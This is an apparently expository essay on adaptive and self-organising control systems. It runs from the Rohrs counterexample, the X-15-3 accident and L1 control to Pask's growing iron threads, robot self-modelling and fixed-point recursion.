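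Some plants allow much lower regret. Liu shows that, for plants close to a known one, regret growth can be kept to log T if controller identifiability holds, but must be at least √T if it fails. Vignola and colleagues prove a bound proportional to log²T, which is about 190 when T is a million steps, for a controller that probes only during a short warm-up. Their result includes goals that don't penalize the action, for which more plants satisfy the identifiability condition. They also simulated a cart balancing a pole for 700,000 steps. One controller was given the proportions in which a push affects the cart and the pole, which follow from the pole's length, and had to learn only the strength of the push. Its regret grew visibly more slowly than that of a controller without this information.

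These rates leave out constants, which can be enormous. The constant in the log²T bound grows without limit as a plant approaches one where identifiability fails. Vignola and colleagues also prove a √T lower bound for a family of such plants, but with free actions its formula is negative until about 44 million steps. The bound therefore shows how regret must eventually grow but provides very little information about shorter runs.

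More seriously for the furnace, the controller of Vignola and colleagues must start with a gain that already stabilises the true plant, and nobody can supply one for a furnace whose wires may be swapped. The controller returns permanently to its starting gain if the error becomes too large or the estimated model yields no acceptable new gain. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* notes that earlier methods of this type need either a stabilising controller at the start or very small initial errors in the estimates.

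*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) addresses this case for a plant whose own dynamics are known but whose response to the input has unknown strength and sign. The controller is designed for the worst plant and the worst disturbances within given bounds, rather than for an average over likely plants. It acts on its estimate when the data already favour one sign, and randomises its action otherwise. A push that is equally likely to go either way favours neither sign on average, but its result still shows which sign is right.

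In Rantzer's simulation of an unstable plant with two state variables, the controller did nothing for the first three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its action for one step and quickly learned the input's effect. For this example, the theorem guarantees that the expected total cost never exceeds 100 times the sum of the squared disturbances. The method so far handles only single-input plants whose own dynamics the designer already knows.

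## When the rule changes as fast as the process it controls

A fast update rule reduces the time a controller spends with bad settings. But the update rule also forms a second feedback loop around the first, in which the setting affects the plant, the plant's output determines the error, and the error changes the setting. This second loop can become unstable even if the plant would be stable with any one setting held constant.

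### Doubling the command

The MIT rule provides a simple example. Suppose the designer knows everything about a plant except its strength, kp:

d²y/dt² + a·dy/dt + b·y = kp·u

Engineers write this plant as kp/(s² + as + b), where s stands for differentiation. The reference model has the same form, but its strength is km, which the designer chooses. The controller multiplies the command r by a single setting θ, so its output is u = θr. The right value of θ is km/kp.

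If the command is a constant R, the slope in the MIT rule settles at a constant multiple of R. Merging the other constants into an adaptation gain g gives

dθ/dt = −g·km·R·e

Once the model's output has settled, the error obeys

d³e/dt³ + a·d²e/dt² + b·de/dt + g·km·kp·R²·e = 0

By Routh's criterion, a standard stability test, the error dies away only if g·km·kp·R² is less than ab. R is squared because a larger command both strengthens θ's effect on the plant and makes the error change θ faster.

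Let a, b, km and kp all be 1, and let g be 0.5. With R = 1, the left side is 0.5 and the loop is stable. The error oscillates, and each cycle is about 28% as large as the one before. With R = 2, the left side is 2, and each cycle is about 2.5 times as large as the one before. The loop becomes unstable above R = 1.41, so tests that use only small commands would not reveal the problem.

Because θ only scales the command, this plant is stable when θ is held at any constant value, so the instability comes entirely from changes in θ.

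### Averaging over the faster motion

Averaging theory explains why slow adaptation is safer. If θ changes slowly, the plant has time to settle before θ has moved far. We can then calculate the plant's motion as if θ were constant and replace the update rule with its average over that motion. If the adaptation gain is small enough, the real θ stays close to the averaged one. If the averaged θ also converges exponentially to some value, the real θ stays near that value.

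In the example, the averaged equation is dθ/dt = −gR²·(θ − 1). Disturbances in the plant decay with a time constant of 2, meaning they shrink to about 37% of their initial size in 2 time units.

| gR² | Time constant in the averaged equation | What the real loop does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | settles with a time constant of 19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | oscillates and settles with a time constant of 5.7 |
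| 2 | 0.5 | oscillates with growing swings |

The averaged equation is stable for every positive g, so it does not predict the instability in the last row. It is accurate only when θ changes much more slowly than the plant.

Averaging also reveals a problem that slow adaptation cannot solve. Many update rules multiply the error by another signal from the loop. If both are sine waves of the same frequency, their average product is proportional to cos φ, where φ is the phase difference between them. A neglected delay can push φ past 90° and make the average negative. θ then drifts away from the right value, and a smaller adaptation gain only slows the drift.

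### The Rohrs counterexample

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) simulated a controller whose designer has left some fast behaviour out of the plant's model. The designer assumes the plant is 2/(s + 1), with a time constant of one second. The real plant also contains the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which adds two poles whose effects die away 15 times faster, with hardly any oscillation. Many engineers would ignore these poles.

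The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the controller is u = kr·r + ky·y. For the simplified plant, kr = 1.5 and ky = −1 would match the model exactly. The simulations start near these values, at kr = 1.14 and ky = −0.65.

The simplified plant is stable with any constant ky below 0.5, no matter how negative. When the two fast poles are included, the loop also becomes unstable if ky falls below about −17, where it starts to oscillate at 16.1 radians per second.

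| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | ky drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | ky drifts, then unstable |

Rohrs and colleagues traced the failures to what they called infinite-gain operators. The update rule multiplies the error by a signal from the loop and sums the product over time. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product generally has a constant part, so the sum keeps growing. A small, persistent error can therefore change the settings without limit.

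This can destabilise the loop in two ways. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle, so the correction arrives with the wrong sign and enlarges the error. In the first simulation, the loop became violently unstable while its gains were still well inside the range that would keep it stable if they were constant. At 8 radians per second, the delay is too short to reverse the correction, but a persistent disturbance still makes ky drift until the loop fails. A weaker disturbance only postpones the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so reducing that disturbance to a tenth makes the time 100 times as long.

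The 1983 report concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods unless someone fixed this reaction to disturbances. The journal version by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) was milder, allowing the algorithms to be used where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" could guarantee stability.

### Objections to the conclusion

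In a commentary printed with the journal version, Åström argued that infinite-gain operators did not fully explain the problem. He attributed it to a lack of persistent excitation, because a constant command can determine only one of the controller's two settings.

In the counterexample, the output settles exactly on a constant target whenever kr = 0.5 − ky and the loop is stable. Both ky = −1, kr = 1.5 and ky = −17, kr = 17.5 satisfy this equation, but the second pair is nearly unstable. Disturbances can push the gains along this line with nothing to oppose them, just as they push the estimates before a burst. A sinusoidal command replaces the line with a single point, and Åström held that the fast poles do no harm if the sinusoid is slow and large enough. A designer who can't choose the command can add a probing signal, or follow Åström's rule, "don't fit a model to bad data", and switch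 adaptation off when the data are poor.

With enough excitation, the ideal adaptive loop is exponentially stable, so it tolerates some modelling error and some disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues, who trace this argument to a 1982 paper by Anderson, replied that the tolerated amount might be extremely small. They also pointed out that the commands that caused instability in their simulations counted as sufficiently exciting by the usual measure. The excitation must therefore be mostly at low frequencies, where the designer's model is accurate.

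Anderson warns that an identified model may hold only for a limited range of controllers, and the warning also applies here. The simplified plant is a good model when ky is −1 but useless when ky is −17.

The counterexample shows that the stability proofs of the time did not cover real plants. But the further claim that adaptive control was impractical seems too strong, since self-tuning regulators had been running paper machines and steering ships for years. By 1985, Rohrs and colleagues were themselves asking how those working systems differed from the ones they had analysed.

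### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, a rocket plane with an adaptive controller broke apart over California, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The plane, the X-15-3, was the only one of the three X-15s with this controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) describes how the MH-96 worked. It compared the plane's rates of rotation with those of a reference model and multiplied the difference by a gain. A second mechanism, the gain changer, filtered the controller's output to pick out oscillations at around half a cycle per second. It lowered the gain when these oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. This kept the gain close to the edge of instability at all times, where performance was best. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two planes.

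On the fatal flight, an electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded the controls. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was excessive, and the plane's heading began to drift. At its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, the plane was pointing 15° to the right of its path. It continued to turn, began to descend at right angles to its path and entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the plane was now upside down and diving at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, an oscillation of steady size, which prevented further recovery. The plane broke up under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

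Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data, so they worked from the radio transcript. They simulated the plane and the MH-96, and modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two control surfaces that govern pitch and roll. The simulated plane drifted to about 15°, left its path, spun, and developed a limit cycle in its adaptive gain. But the simulated wing-rocking was not excessive, and the plane never came out of the spin.

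The 80% loss is an assumption that produces a similar crash, so it doesn't show what the disturbance did. Dydek and colleagues also simulated a modern adaptive controller that survived the same failure, and concluded that it would have made all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights safe. One simulated failure is weak evidence for that, especially since they designed the new controller to handle losses of control effectiveness.

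The gain changer's limit cycle began after the spin, so it could not have caused the original drift, though it probably removed the last chance of recovery. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original investigation found that technical problems had added to Adams's workload and that vertigo had contributed. The accident board recommended that the control room receive the plane's heading by telemetry.

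NASA later reopened the case, and Orr, Statler and Barshi analysed it using reconstructed flight data. They describe failures of electrical power, instruments and flight control that affected both the pilot's decisions and the plane's motion, and they also blame the design of the pilot's interface. An Edwards Air Force Base photo caption, *X-15 in flight*, quotes a NASA report as saying that the plane crashed "due to a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". That explanation is too incomplete to account for the whole accident, because it omits the electrical and instrument failures and the interface design.

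### Remedies and their costs

The last row of the Rohrs table is useful for comparing remedies. The target is zero, and a constant disturbance of 3.0 adds to the output. With ky held constant, the output settles at 3/(1 − 2ky), which always leaves some error. The update rule lowers ky at a rate equal to the square of this error, so ky reaches −17 after about 800 seconds.

| Remedy | Where ky ends up | Remaining error |
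|---|---|---|
| None | past −17 | grows without limit |
| Adaptation ten times slower | past −17, after ten times as long | grows without limit |
| Dead zone of 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.50 |
| Leakage with σ = 0.075 | −2.8 | 0.46 |
| Projection with a lower bound of −5 | −5 | 0.27 |

Slower adaptation stabilizes the first example in this section at R = 2, provided g is below 0.25. But the speed of adaptation depends on R². With g = 0.2 and R = 0.1, θ has a time constant of about 500, compared with 2 for the plant. Designers can reduce this dependence by dividing the update by a measure of the signals' size.

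A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is below a threshold, so the controller no longer corrects small errors, even ones it could have removed. The designer also needs to know roughly how large the disturbances will be. With a threshold of 0.05, ky would drift past −17 before the error became small enough to stop adaptation.

Leakage, or σ-modification, adds a term −σθ to the update rule, which continually pulls every setting back towards zero. As a result, the controller no longer settles at the right setting, even without a disturbance. In the first example with R = 1, a σ of 0.075 holds θ at 0.87 instead of 1, so the output stays 13% below the model's. At R = 2, leakage can stabilise the loop only if σ exceeds 0.62, and the output then settles at least 24% too low. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so it stops when the error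 is zero.

Projection stops a setting at the edge of a range the designer has chosen. The range has to contain a good setting and exclude dangerous ones, so the designer must know something about both. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that projection keeps all signals bounded for a class of neglected dynamics, whatever state the plant starts in. The proof assumes that the controller measures every state variable of the modelled plant. The result guarantees that the error stays finite, but the error may not become small.

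In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen notes that robust modifications generally give up exact tracking of the reference model. Nguyen proposes another damping term, whose strength ν the designer can calculate rather than find by trial and error. In one example with very fast adaptation, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilises the standard controller, while the modified one tolerates 0.28 seconds. However, the modified controller's output settles at 1.5 when the model's output is 1. Nguyen also calculates that ν must be at least 0.117 to stabilise the Rohrs plant, but the calculation uses the two fast poles that the designer is assumed not to know about.

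### Fast estimates behind a slow filter

L1 control filters rapid variations out of its estimate before acting on it, so the designer can make the estimator very fast. In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) argue that this separates adaptation from robustness, and that only sensor noise and computing power limit the speed of adaptation.

Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, recreated the Rohrs counterexample in flight. The group included developers of L1 control and Lena Valavani, who co-wrote the original counterexample. They put an adaptive layer on top of a small drone's commercial autopilot and used software to add the neglected dynamics to the measured turn rate. The commanded turn rate was a constant plus a sine wave at 1.6 radians per second, the frequency at which the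 combined system delays its input by half a cycle.

With a standard model-reference controller, the settings drifted and the adaptive commands exceeded 100 degrees per second in both directions. With adaptation 1.5 times faster, the settings diverged after 110 seconds. Adding e-modification kept the system stable, but the drone could not follow even the constant part of the command. With L1 control, the drone remained stable and followed the constant part, but not the sine wave. In a final test, the team let the standard controller go unstable and then switched to L1, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds.

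They also jammed an aileron in ground simulations that included the flight hardware, and later freed it.

| Controller | Recovery after the aileron jammed | Recovery after it came free |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot with no adaptive layer | about 20 s | not given |
| Model-reference | about 20 s | became unstable |
| Model-reference with e-modification | about 35 s | about 50 s |
| L1 | 15 s | 15 s |

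L1 performed best, but only slightly better than the autopilot without adaptation. Xargay and colleagues acknowledge that the e-modification controller might have tracked better with further tuning. In turbulence, L1's estimate hit the bounds the team had set, and the controller oscillated for about three seconds.

A more basic criticism is that L1 control may hardly adapt. The flight-tested version estimates one quantity, an imaginary extra input d that would account for the difference between the drone and its reference model. With an adaptation gain of 30,000, the estimate follows d almost immediately. The reference model was 1.5/(s + 1.5), so d is approximately (1/1.5)·dy/dt + y − u. The controller passes this through a filter with a bandwidth of 0.6 radians per second and subtracts the result from the command. Solving for u gives

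u = r − 0.4y + 0.6·∫(r − y)dt

This is a PI controller (a PID controller without the rate-of-change term) with constant gains. As long as the estimate stays within its bounds, it acts like the accumulated error in an ordinary autopilot. The estimate is then part of the controller's state, and the rule does not change. Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley made a similar criticism of L1 designs in *Adaptation Is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2016).

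The formula also shows that this controller could not recover from a reversal like the furnace's swapped wires. If the drone responded like its reference model but in the opposite direction, the turn rate's deviation from its target would double about every 1.2 seconds. The homeostat or a self-tuning regulator could recover because it can change the sign of its gain.

L1 still gives engineers a systematic way to design a robust controller, and it probably behaved so predictably because its rule is nearly constant. Xargay and colleagues list a lack of predictability among the main obstacles to certifying adaptive flight control.

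Adaptive controllers now often work alongside conventional ones that limit the damage the adaptive ones can do. Xargay and colleagues believe they would probably have lost their drone if one of the failures simulated on the ground had happened in flight and the autopilot had no built-in limits on the commands it accepts. Adaptive control has also been tested on crewed aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the US Air Force Test Pilot School validated a University of Illinois adaptive controller designed to work with any fly-by-wire aircraft.

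## Changing the structure as well as the numbers

A typical adaptive controller can change its gains, but its designer decides how many gains there are and what each one multiplies. Suppose a draught cools the furnace by 3 degrees per step, so that x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) − 3. Under the rule u = −k·x, even a gain just below the stability limit of 2.2 leaves the furnace about 1.5 degrees too cold, because the heater does nothing when the error is zero. The rule u = −k·x + 3 eliminates the error. A controller that could add this term itself would change the structure of its rule as well as the numbers in it.

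### A table of rules that rewrites itself

A fuzzy controller stores its rule as a list of sentences, such as "if the furnace is hot and getting hotter, cut the power a lot". Each word can apply partially, so a reading 2.5 degrees above target might count as 0.4 hot and 0.6 on target. If the rule for "hot" calls for an action of −2 and the rule for "on target" calls for 0, the controller weights the actions by 0.4 and 0.6 and gets −0.8. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) lists milestones including a steam engine controller by Mamdani and Assilian in 1974 and controllers for a heat exchanger and a cement kiln in 1977. The method doesn't need a precise mathematical description of the plant (*Fuzzy control and an evaluation of the self-organizing fuzzy controller*, 1989), so it suits industrial processes that are hard to model.

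It does need someone to write the rules. In 1979 T. J. Procyk and E. H. Mamdani published a controller that writes and corrects its own, in a paper called *A Linguistic Self-Organizing Process Controller*. At each step it does the following:

1. It classifies the present error and its trend, and looks them up in a second table, which scores the plant's response. The score is zero if the plant is on target or returning to it well enough. Otherwise it gives the size and direction of the change that would have been better.
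2. It converts this change in the plant's output into a change in the controller's action, using a rough model of how one affects the other.
3. It finds the rule that acted a set number of steps earlier, because the plant takes time to respond.
4. It deletes that rule and writes a new one for the same situation, which calls for the old action plus the correction.
5. It acts on the current table of rules.

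The furnace needs a delay to show why the third step matters. Suppose it holds its temperature when the heater does nothing, and each action takes four steps to show:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t−3)

"Hot" and "cold" mean more than 2 degrees from the target, and "steady" means a change of less than 1 degree per step. To keep the arithmetic simple, each word either applies or doesn't. All nine rules start at zero, and the scoring table is:

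| | Falling | Steady | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| On target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold | +4 | +2 | 0 |

The furnace is steady at 6 degrees above target when the controller starts. The next table compares a controller that corrects the rule from four steps earlier with one that corrects the rule that acted last.

| Step | Error, rule from four steps earlier corrected | Action for "hot and steady" | Error, latest rule corrected | Action for "hot and steady" |
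|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 6 | −4 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 6 | −6 |
| 3 | 6 | −2 | 6 | −8 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −8 |
| 6 | 0 | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| 7 | −2 | −2 | −14 | −8 |

Both controllers get a score of −2 at each of the first four steps. The first adds it to the action taken four steps earlier, which was zero, so each new rule gives an action of −2. Four such actions bring the furnace just inside the target band. The second controller keeps adding corrections to actions that haven't had time to take effect, and the furnace ends up 14 degrees too cold.

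If the wires are swapped, correctly identifying the rule that caused the error doesn't help. An action of −2 then heats the furnace, and by step 7 the error has risen to 14 and the controller has strengthened that rule to −6. The conversion from output to action is correct only if less power means less heat, so the designer must know the sign of the plant's response, as with the MIT rule.

Procyk and Mamdani reported simulations in which the controller built working rules for a range of processes, including some with several inputs and outputs. But they had no counterpart to the Lyapunov proof for gradual adjustment. That proof adds up the errors in a fixed list of gains, so it doesn't apply to a controller that adds and deletes rules. Park, Kandel and Langholz later called the procedure "heuristic and still subjective". The designer still has to choose the scoring table and the delay, which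 the controller never revises. Some later designs replace the scoring table with predictions from a model of the plant, which deals with the delay more directly.

A controller that adds rules can add too many. *A self-organizing fuzzy controller with a fixed maximum number of rules* (Dias and Dourado, 1999) describes a controller that builds its rules from live data, with very little prior knowledge of the process, but caps their number. The paper proposes it for stable plants with stable zeros, which excludes the usual furnace because it is unstable without control.

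### New parts, or old parts switched on

The fuzzy controller may not change its structure at all. The nine rules in the example started at zero, so one could equally say that the table had nine adjustable numbers all along. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask made this point more generally in *The Natural History of Networks*. He wrote that a process that creates new elements is always equivalent to one that activates elements from a large existing stock, and that a network that grows connections is equivalent to a fully connected one that loses them.

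Pask returned to the difference with a measure proposed by von Foerster:

R = 1 − H/Hmax

Von Foerster called a system self-organising while its redundancy, R, is rising. R is 1 − H/Hmax, where H is the variety of the system's behaviour and Hmax is the greatest variety it could have. Suppose a controller has eight possible states and uses four of them equally often. Measured in bits, H is 2 and Hmax is 3, so R is 1/3. If the controller builds constraints within its existing structure and uses only two states, equally often, R rises to 2/3. If it instead enlarges its structure by gaining a part that doubles its possible states to 16, and still uses four equally often, R rises to 1/2.

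Pask (1961), in *The Cybernetics of Evolutionary Processes and of Self Organising Systems*, points out a problem with the second kind of change. Hmax is part of the description of the system, so if Hmax changes, the observer is now describing a different system. This is the old difficulty about machines that change their own rules, and Pask's answer was similarly practical. He kept the idea of a self-organising system because it fits how people think about the development of organisms.

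In practice, the stock of unused parts has to contain whatever the controller will turn out to need. A designer can list nine combinations of error and trend in advance, but it is much harder to list every sensor that might someday be useful to a machine. Pask tried to build machines that didn't require their designer to make such a list.

### Metal threads that grow under reward

By the late 1950s Pask had already built a successful adaptive machine, SAKI, with ordinary electrical parts. It trained people to use card-punching keyboards, giving them more time and brighter hints on the keys that caused trouble and withdrawing the help as they improved. According to Bird and Di Paolo (2008), in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, SAKI cut training time by a conservatively estimated 30% to 50%, and customers bought or leased fifty of the machines. But SAKI could sense only the timing and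 accuracy of key presses, because its designer had wired it to sense nothing else.

Pask's electrochemical devices had no such fixed list. He put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a limited supply of current. Where the current was strongest, a thread of iron grew out from the negative electrode. The thread conducted much better than the solution, so it drew more current and changed where the next thread would grow. The acid in the solution dissolved any thread that carried too little current, so threads competed for the supply. They forked when two paths were about equally good, and sometimes merged.

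In the two coupled equations, the thread network corresponded to the setting θ and the currents to the state x. The same iron carried the signals and determined how the network would develop.

To train the device, Pask raised the current limit whenever it did what he wanted. This reward allowed the network to grow but didn't specify which part should grow. A thread network responds slightly to many disturbances, such as vibration, acidity and magnetic fields. If the response to vibration brought in more current, the part that vibrated could grow, and the network would become more sensitive to vibration. The reward enlarged every mechanism that was active at the time, much as the pleasure signal in Turing's P-type machine made all its tentative entries permanent. The fuzzy controller is far more selective, because it corrects one rule from a few steps earlier.

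The networks also had a simple form of memory. When Pask redistributed the current, a new network began to form, but the old one tended to return if he restored the original distribution. The longer a network had been stable, the more slowly it broke down and the faster it came back. The threads also grew back when Pask and Stafford Beer, a cybernetician at United Steel, cut pieces out of them.

Pask imagined controllers of this sort growing inside chemical plants, perhaps on the surface of a catalyst, and being "sold by the cubic foot". He conceded that iron threads had few practical uses. Beer had been looking for other self-organising materials, and had tried feeding iron filings to water fleas so that he could influence the fleas with magnets. The uneaten filings eventually disrupted the colony.

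### Did it grow an ear?

The best-known claim about these devices is that one of them learned to hear. Beer recalled in 2001 that one night in 1956 or 1957 he and Pask decided to reward a thread network for responding to sound. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic. Pask said "It's growing an ear" as he watched the cell, while Beer was leaning out of the window.

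In the discussion printed after *The Natural History of Networks*, Pask himself said that the ear could distinguish a sound of about 50 cycles per second from one of about 100. Training took roughly half a day, and once the device recognised sound at all, it learned to tell the two sounds apart more quickly. The ear was a gap in the thread structure with small fibres that resonated at the frequency of the sound. Pask added that he could give nothing "more detailed than this qualitative assertion".

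That leaves out almost everything needed to judge the result, including the number of trials and errors, how an untrained network responded, and a clear account of how the reward worked. Fifty cycles per second is also the frequency of British mains electricity, and 100 is twice that, so a convincing test would have had to rule out electrical interference. When the session chairman asked about other stimuli such as acidity, Pask mentioned the ear and a magnetic receptor. Later accounts add a device sensitive to acidity.

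Beer isn't an ideal witness either. He described the night more than forty years later, and by his own account he was looking at the street. He also reported that he went from complete novice to eight keys per second on SAKI within 45 minutes. That is nearly 29,000 keys per hour, compared with SAKI's expert standard of 7,000 to 10,000. People can type faster in a short burst than over a full hour, but *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* itself treats the figure as remarkable.

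Historians have mostly accepted the claims about the ear. Bird and Di Paolo treat it as a real demonstration, though they say in a note that they lack clear information about the experiment and know of no independent replication. The notice for Peter Cariani's talk *To Grow An Ear* (1995) presents the device's ability to distinguish sounds as fact, and Cariani (1998) cites it as an example of constructing entirely new sensors. These endorsements appear to rest on the same few reports, so they add little independent support.

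The evidence that the threads grew is much stronger. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, includes photographs of a thread that Bird grew in copper sulphate and sulphuric acid. Vibration could plausibly have affected such delicate structures, but the claim that reward taught one of them to distinguish two tones remains unproven.

Bird and colleagues describe a second, far better documented self-built sensor. Paul Layzell made a circuit board on which a computer could connect transistors through about 1,500 switches. An evolutionary program tried many settings, scored the resulting circuits, and varied the better ones. Layzell wanted oscillators without capacitors, and ten of his 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other circuits did not oscillate stably but still scored well, because they used the board's tracks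 as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers.

Layzell could in principle have listed all of the roughly 10⁴⁵¹ settings of those switches, but the list would not have included the aerial, an accidental property of the board that the program exploited. A controller built from known parts can therefore acquire a function that its designer never considered. In this case, the new function raised the score without doing the task, because the score rewarded strong output even when it was just noise.

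### Robots that model their own bodies

When a walking robot loses part of a leg, new gains may not solve the problem, because the controller's model no longer matches the robot's body. In the 2006 paper *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson showed a way to rebuild the model. Their robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its software had a list of the body parts but no information about how they were joined.

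1. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded the tilt.
2. The software evolved 15 candidate models, each a simulated body that would have tilted in roughly the same way.
3. It looked for a movement on which the candidates disagreed most, and the robot carried it out.
4. After 16 movements, the software took the best model and evolved a gait for it in simulation.
5. The robot used this gait to walk.

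The third step is a form of probing, as when a controller departs from its usual rule to tell apart two furnaces with the same record. The most informative action may be bad for the task, but this matters less for a robot lying on a laboratory floor than for a furnace that has to stay on target.

In 30 runs, this method found the correct arrangement of the body 13 times. Two versions that chose their movements at random found it 7 and 8 times out of 30. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few runs it could be due to chance. When the team removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and derived a new, limping gait. Bongard and colleagues pointed out that physical trial and error can take hundreds or thousands of trials to find a gait.

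A robot can sometimes adapt to damage without knowing what has broken, though. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 gaits, computed in advance for its undamaged body. When damaged, the robot tried a few promising gaits from different parts of the map and used the results to predict which others were worth trying. It usually found a good one in under two minutes. This is a guided version of random search, and it depends on the map containing a gait that suits the damaged body.

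More recent self-models require much less prior knowledge of the body. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson had a robot arm learn its own shape and movement from ordinary camera images, without a list of parts. The arm could plan its movements with this model and update it after damage. In *Controlling Diverse Robots by Inferring Jacobian Fields with Deep Networks* (2025), Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how each visible point of a robot would move in response to each motor command. The paper covers rigid arms and a soft, air-driven hand that would be very hard to model from engineering drawings. On a robotic hand with several fingers, the controller kept joint errors below 3 degrees and fingertip errors below 4 millimetres, using a single camera.

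Li and colleagues needed several cameras for the training and had to repeat it for each robot. After training, the network's weights stay constant, and the controller calculates its commands from them. The controller changes its rule only if something restarts the training, so a robot that has to cope with damage also needs a way to detect that its model has become inaccurate. The simplest trigger is a persistent gap between the predicted and actual movement.

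### A controller for the Ashby Box

The robots' bodies stay the same between accidents, but the responses of Ashby's small box can change at every step. The box is a non-trivial machine with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. Its table has 16 entries, each giving one of four outputs and one of four next states, so there are 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible boxes, though many differ only in how the states are numbered.

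Andrei Cretu of Ohio State University designed an observer that also controls machines of this kind. Cretu (2019) writes in *Learning the Ashby Box* that the observer must use the results of its interactions to "construct, deconstruct and reconstruct its own function" if it is to gain and keep control of the box. Cretu starts from the assumptions built into the box rather than from a theory of learning, and offers the observer's algorithm as the basis of a general-purpose learning system that needs no teacher.

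A much smaller box shows why a controller might have to rebuild its function. The box has two buttons, P and Q, and a lamp that the controller should light. The controller starts with a table that has one internal state. It presses P twice, then Q, and the lamp stays off. It presses P again and the lamp lights. The table now has two contradictory entries for P, and changing a single entry can't fix this. If the controller adds a second state and assumes that Q switches between the two, the contradiction disappears. The new table also predicts that pressing Q and then P will leave the lamp off next time, which the controller can test.

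If the owner then rewires the box so that Q does nothing, the prediction fails. The controller has to remove the link it added, and perhaps the second state too. A controller with a fixed number of states could keep adjusting the entries in its table forever without finding a table that works.

If the lamp had a loose connection, a controller that added a state whenever two observations conflicted would keep adding states as the lamp flickered, and its table would grow without predicting any better. A controller that builds its own structure therefore needs some standard for deciding when a new part is worth keeping. It also can't always repeat an observation to check it. Some boxes have states that they never return to after leaving, so the controller's first few presses may make part of the table impossible to learn.

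## Rules that take themselves as input

A controller that adds parts to its own rule needs a second rule for deciding what to add, and its designer may want that second rule to change too. A third rule could change the second, a fourth the third, and so on without end. One way to stop the series is to let a rule act on itself, which is possible with ordinary finite rules. The main tool is the fixed point, a value that a function returns unchanged.

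### Halve it and add one

If you halve a number, add one, and keep doing the same to the result, you approach 2 whatever number you start with. Starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, while starting from 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. This happens because each step halves the distance from 2.

Von Foerster called such a value an eigenvalue, from the German *eigen*, "own", and built a theory of perception on it. In this theory, as Rocha (1996) explains in *Eigenbehavior and Symbols*, each observation results from applying some operation of sensing and moving to the previous one. The observer treats whatever stops changing after many repetitions as an object.

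The mathematician Louis Kauffman calls the stable result an eigenform. In *Eigenforms*, he writes that a brick wall seems solid to us because of the actions we can perform on it, but a neutrino passes straight through, so the wall is not an eigenform for the neutrino. Kauffman does not deny an underlying reality. In his 1979 address *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, von Foerster rejected objectivity, in the sense of keeping the observer's properties out of the description. He argued that an observer without properties could not describe anything.

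The arithmetic supports much less than this. The number 2 depends only on the rule, so an observer who worked this way would see the same object whatever was there. For the outside world to affect the result, the rule needs an input, such as x/2 + w, where w is a signal from outside. The result then settles at 2w, which depends on both the observer's operation and the signal. This fits von Foerster's theory, but it fits equally well with the ordinary view that our perceptions are stable because the things we perceive are stable.

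A fixed point can also exist without any process reaching it. Glanville asked Kauffman whether every recursion has a fixed point. Kauffman first said no, because many processes oscillate, but then offered a proof that every recursion has one. Let J be the infinite expression F(F(F(...))). Adding another F in front leaves J unchanged, so F(J) = J. Kauffman calls this fixed point imaginary, and four simple rules show why the word matters.

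| Rule | Fixed point | Results starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve and add one | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 |
| Subtract from one | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Double and add one | −1 | 1, 3, 7, 15 |
| Add one | no number | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

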